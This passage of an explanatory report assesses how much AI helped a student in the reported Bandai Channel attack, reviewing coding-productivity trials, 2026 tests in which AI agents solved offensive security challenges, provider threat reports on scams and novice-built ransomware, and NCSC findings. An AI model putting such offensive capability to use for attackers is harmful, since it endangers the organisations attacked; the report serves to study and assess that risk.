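Rewriting slow code is ordinary programming, and researchers have studied how AI helps with that more than how it helps with hacking. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 professional programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more. Some of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell the assistant.

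Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In their trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The results are compatible because the tasks were so different. A web server is a small, self-contained program that an AI model can write from a short description. The developers in the later trial already knew their projects in detail, and had to check and correct code that a model had written without that background. The student's reported request was probably more like the web server, since a program that repeats one action many times can be short. But like the developers, he already knew his own code, and neither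 trial measured whether AI made the finished programs run faster.

After finishing the later trial, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down. The student could be just as wrong about how much ChatGPT helped him. Even if he honestly told the police that it solved his problem, he may not know how long he would have needed without it.

A trial based on this case would be simple and could be harmless. Researchers could recruit teenagers with several years of programming experience and ask them to speed up a slow program that sorts photographs or renames files. Half would have the ChatGPT of November 2025 and half would have only the internet. The researchers would then compare how fast the final programs ran, how long the work took and how many participants gave up. The last comparison would show whether AI keeps people going who would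 otherwise have lost interest.

### Why results from 2026 don't fit an attack in 2025

Newer tests overstate the help available to the student because AI models improved quickly after the attack. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from the RAND trial to an AI agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been allowed eight hours and almost never finished the harder challenges.

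The agent needed little supervision, and the researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge. This is good evidence that a novice could have got the same results, though no novices took part. The practice systems had no defenders, so neither study tested how AI affects an attack on a company that keeps blocking the attacker, as Bandai Namco Filmworks reportedly did.

Progress was similar in reverse engineering. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on the two programs that Basque and colleagues had given to people. Each model analysed each program five times without human help. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best human analysts on both programs, to within one point out of seven. The other six were less consistent, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants in the RAND trial had used only months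 earlier.

AISI measures the same trend by the length of the security tasks that models can complete, based on how long each task takes a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would grow about sixfold in a year. Newer models have since improved faster than AISI projected.

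These results matter for future teenagers who find a flaw in a company's system, because an agent may now be able to do the parts of an attack that the Bandai Channel suspect reportedly did himself. They are weak evidence about his own case. The RAND trial is a better guide to the chatbots of his time, and it found no clear benefit for people with technical skills.

### What AI companies see in real misuse

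Besides trials of what AI could do for attackers, there are reports from AI companies on what some attackers have done with it. In its October 2025 threat report, published a month before the attack, OpenAI described people adding AI to old methods to work faster. It found no sign that its models were giving them new ways to attack.

OpenAI's later reports deal largely with fraud and propaganda. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) covers the February 2026 update, in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts that ran romance scams, fake law firms and political influence campaigns. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, but they still needed advertisements and staff to reach their victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian,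 rather than hacking.

Reports about Anthropic's models treat unskilled attackers as a more serious threat. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a seller with little technical skill who had used AI to make ransomware. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya reviewed the company's first year of threat reports and concluded that a lack of skill now stops fewer people from carrying out a complete attack. It added that an attacker's apparent sophistication has become a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

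The difference between the companies may reflect their users, the dates of the reports or what each company chose to publish. A provider can report only the misuse it detects on its own models. It also has reasons to be selective, because a report can make the company look vigilant or its product look dangerous. Large networks make better case studies than a boy asking about slow code, so the absence of similar cases from OpenAI's reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

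Providers can also usually read what a user asked, but may never learn whether the program worked or whom it harmed. In the Bandai Channel case, the public has a fairly detailed account of the damage but almost nothing from the reported ChatGPT conversation.

AI providers can't see all misuse, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately. In July 2026, AISI reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. By that measure, someone in November 2025 could have privately run a model about as capable as the best closed models from early that year. Such a model could probably have handled a request to speed up a short program.

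### What Britain's cyber agency has observed

National agencies learn of attacks from the victims, whichever AI model the attackers used. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The agency said ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

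The NCSC also described "an uplift in capability". An attacker can do more harm without inventing anything if AI lets them search thousands of systems in the time it used to take to search one. The NCSC had already forecast in May 2025 that AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027. According to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, the agency again said in its 2026 annual report that it expected AI to expand existing methods more than it uncovered new flaws.

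The annual report also shows that most break-ins still use ordinary methods. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC handled 337 incidents that needed its support in the year to August 2026. Because it concentrates on cases like these, it will learn more about serious attacks on British organisations than about teenagers.

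The Bandai Channel attack partly resembles the NCSC's description. Police said the attacker was fast and persistent, and the student said ChatGPT helped with speed. But the NCSC was describing agents that carry out much of an attack themselves. The student reportedly got help with code, and he seems to have kept getting past the company's blocks on his own.

The NCSC took a more urgent tone a week later, on 1 December 2026, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that AISI had built. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), so the models had to find a way in that its designers had not prepared. The AI-assisted attacks the NCSC had seen up to November relied on familiar weaknesses, but this result makes it less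 safe to assume that future ones will.
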